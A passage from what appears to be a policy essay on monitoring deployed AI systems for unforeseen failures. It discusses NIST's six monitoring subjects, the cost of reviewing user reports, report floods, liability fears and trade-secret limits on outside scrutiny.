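NIST has not told American companies how to find unforeseen failures. Rao and colleagues say two of the main reasons to monitor AI are to track unforeseen outputs and unexpected consequences, but their report collects difficulties without prescribing methods. They divide monitoring into six subjects: whether a system works, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. An unforeseen failure could belong to any of these, and a company that gave each subject to a different team might split the evidence among the teams.

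Participants said that organisations often don't know what to do with an anomaly once they detect it. Others noted that the people who answer automatic surveys are mostly unhappy, and that research on how people use a system can wait months for approval even when it is exempt from the usual ethics rules. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends too heavily on news coverage.

### Cost, floods of reports, liability and trade secrets

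Companies object that monitoring is expensive and that customers won't pay extra for it. The computing is fairly cheap, as the cost of running Clio shows, but staff cost more. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and one in 100,000 sent a report each week, OpenAI would get 8,000 reports a week. Reading each for two minutes would take about 270 hours, the work of about seven full-time staff. OpenAI can afford that, but a small company that serves a few clinics can't, and would do better to send its reports to a shared system. The shared system would need permanent funding, as VAERS gets from the government, because grants from charities run out.

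Reports could also arrive in much larger numbers, especially during a scandal or an organised campaign. Wei and Heim warn that a system open to every complaint may fill up with reports of ordinary dissatisfaction. A high threshold for mandatory reports keeps a regulator's workload manageable, but it excludes the weak early signs of a new failure. A regulator can meet both needs by requiring companies to report serious incidents and letting anyone report anything through a voluntary channel. Software can group the voluntary reports so that staff don't have to read them all, but someone still has to check for false or hostile ones.

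Lawyers may advise a company not to investigate a suspected fault, because a written record of it could help somebody sue. Some firms keep fewer records for this reason, which makes both monitoring and reporting rules less useful. Legal protection for reports can help. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report. But if the protection also covered transcripts and logs, victims would lose evidence they need. A narrower rule could protect only the report a company files and leave the underlying records available to courts. Penalties for failing to report would also encourage companies to report, as would more lenient treatment for those that do so early.

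The trade-secret objection is strongest when outsiders ask for training data or a model's internal workings. They can usually recognise a cluster without either, but they need to know when the company changed the system and roughly how many people used each version, in which languages and for what purposes. Usage figures can be commercially sensitive too, but a company could give them to a regulator in confidence or publish them in broad ranges. Transcripts are harder to share because they also contain users' private information. An independent body could therefore send the company a precise description of the suspected failure and ask how often it occurs, while the regulator keeps the power to check the answer.
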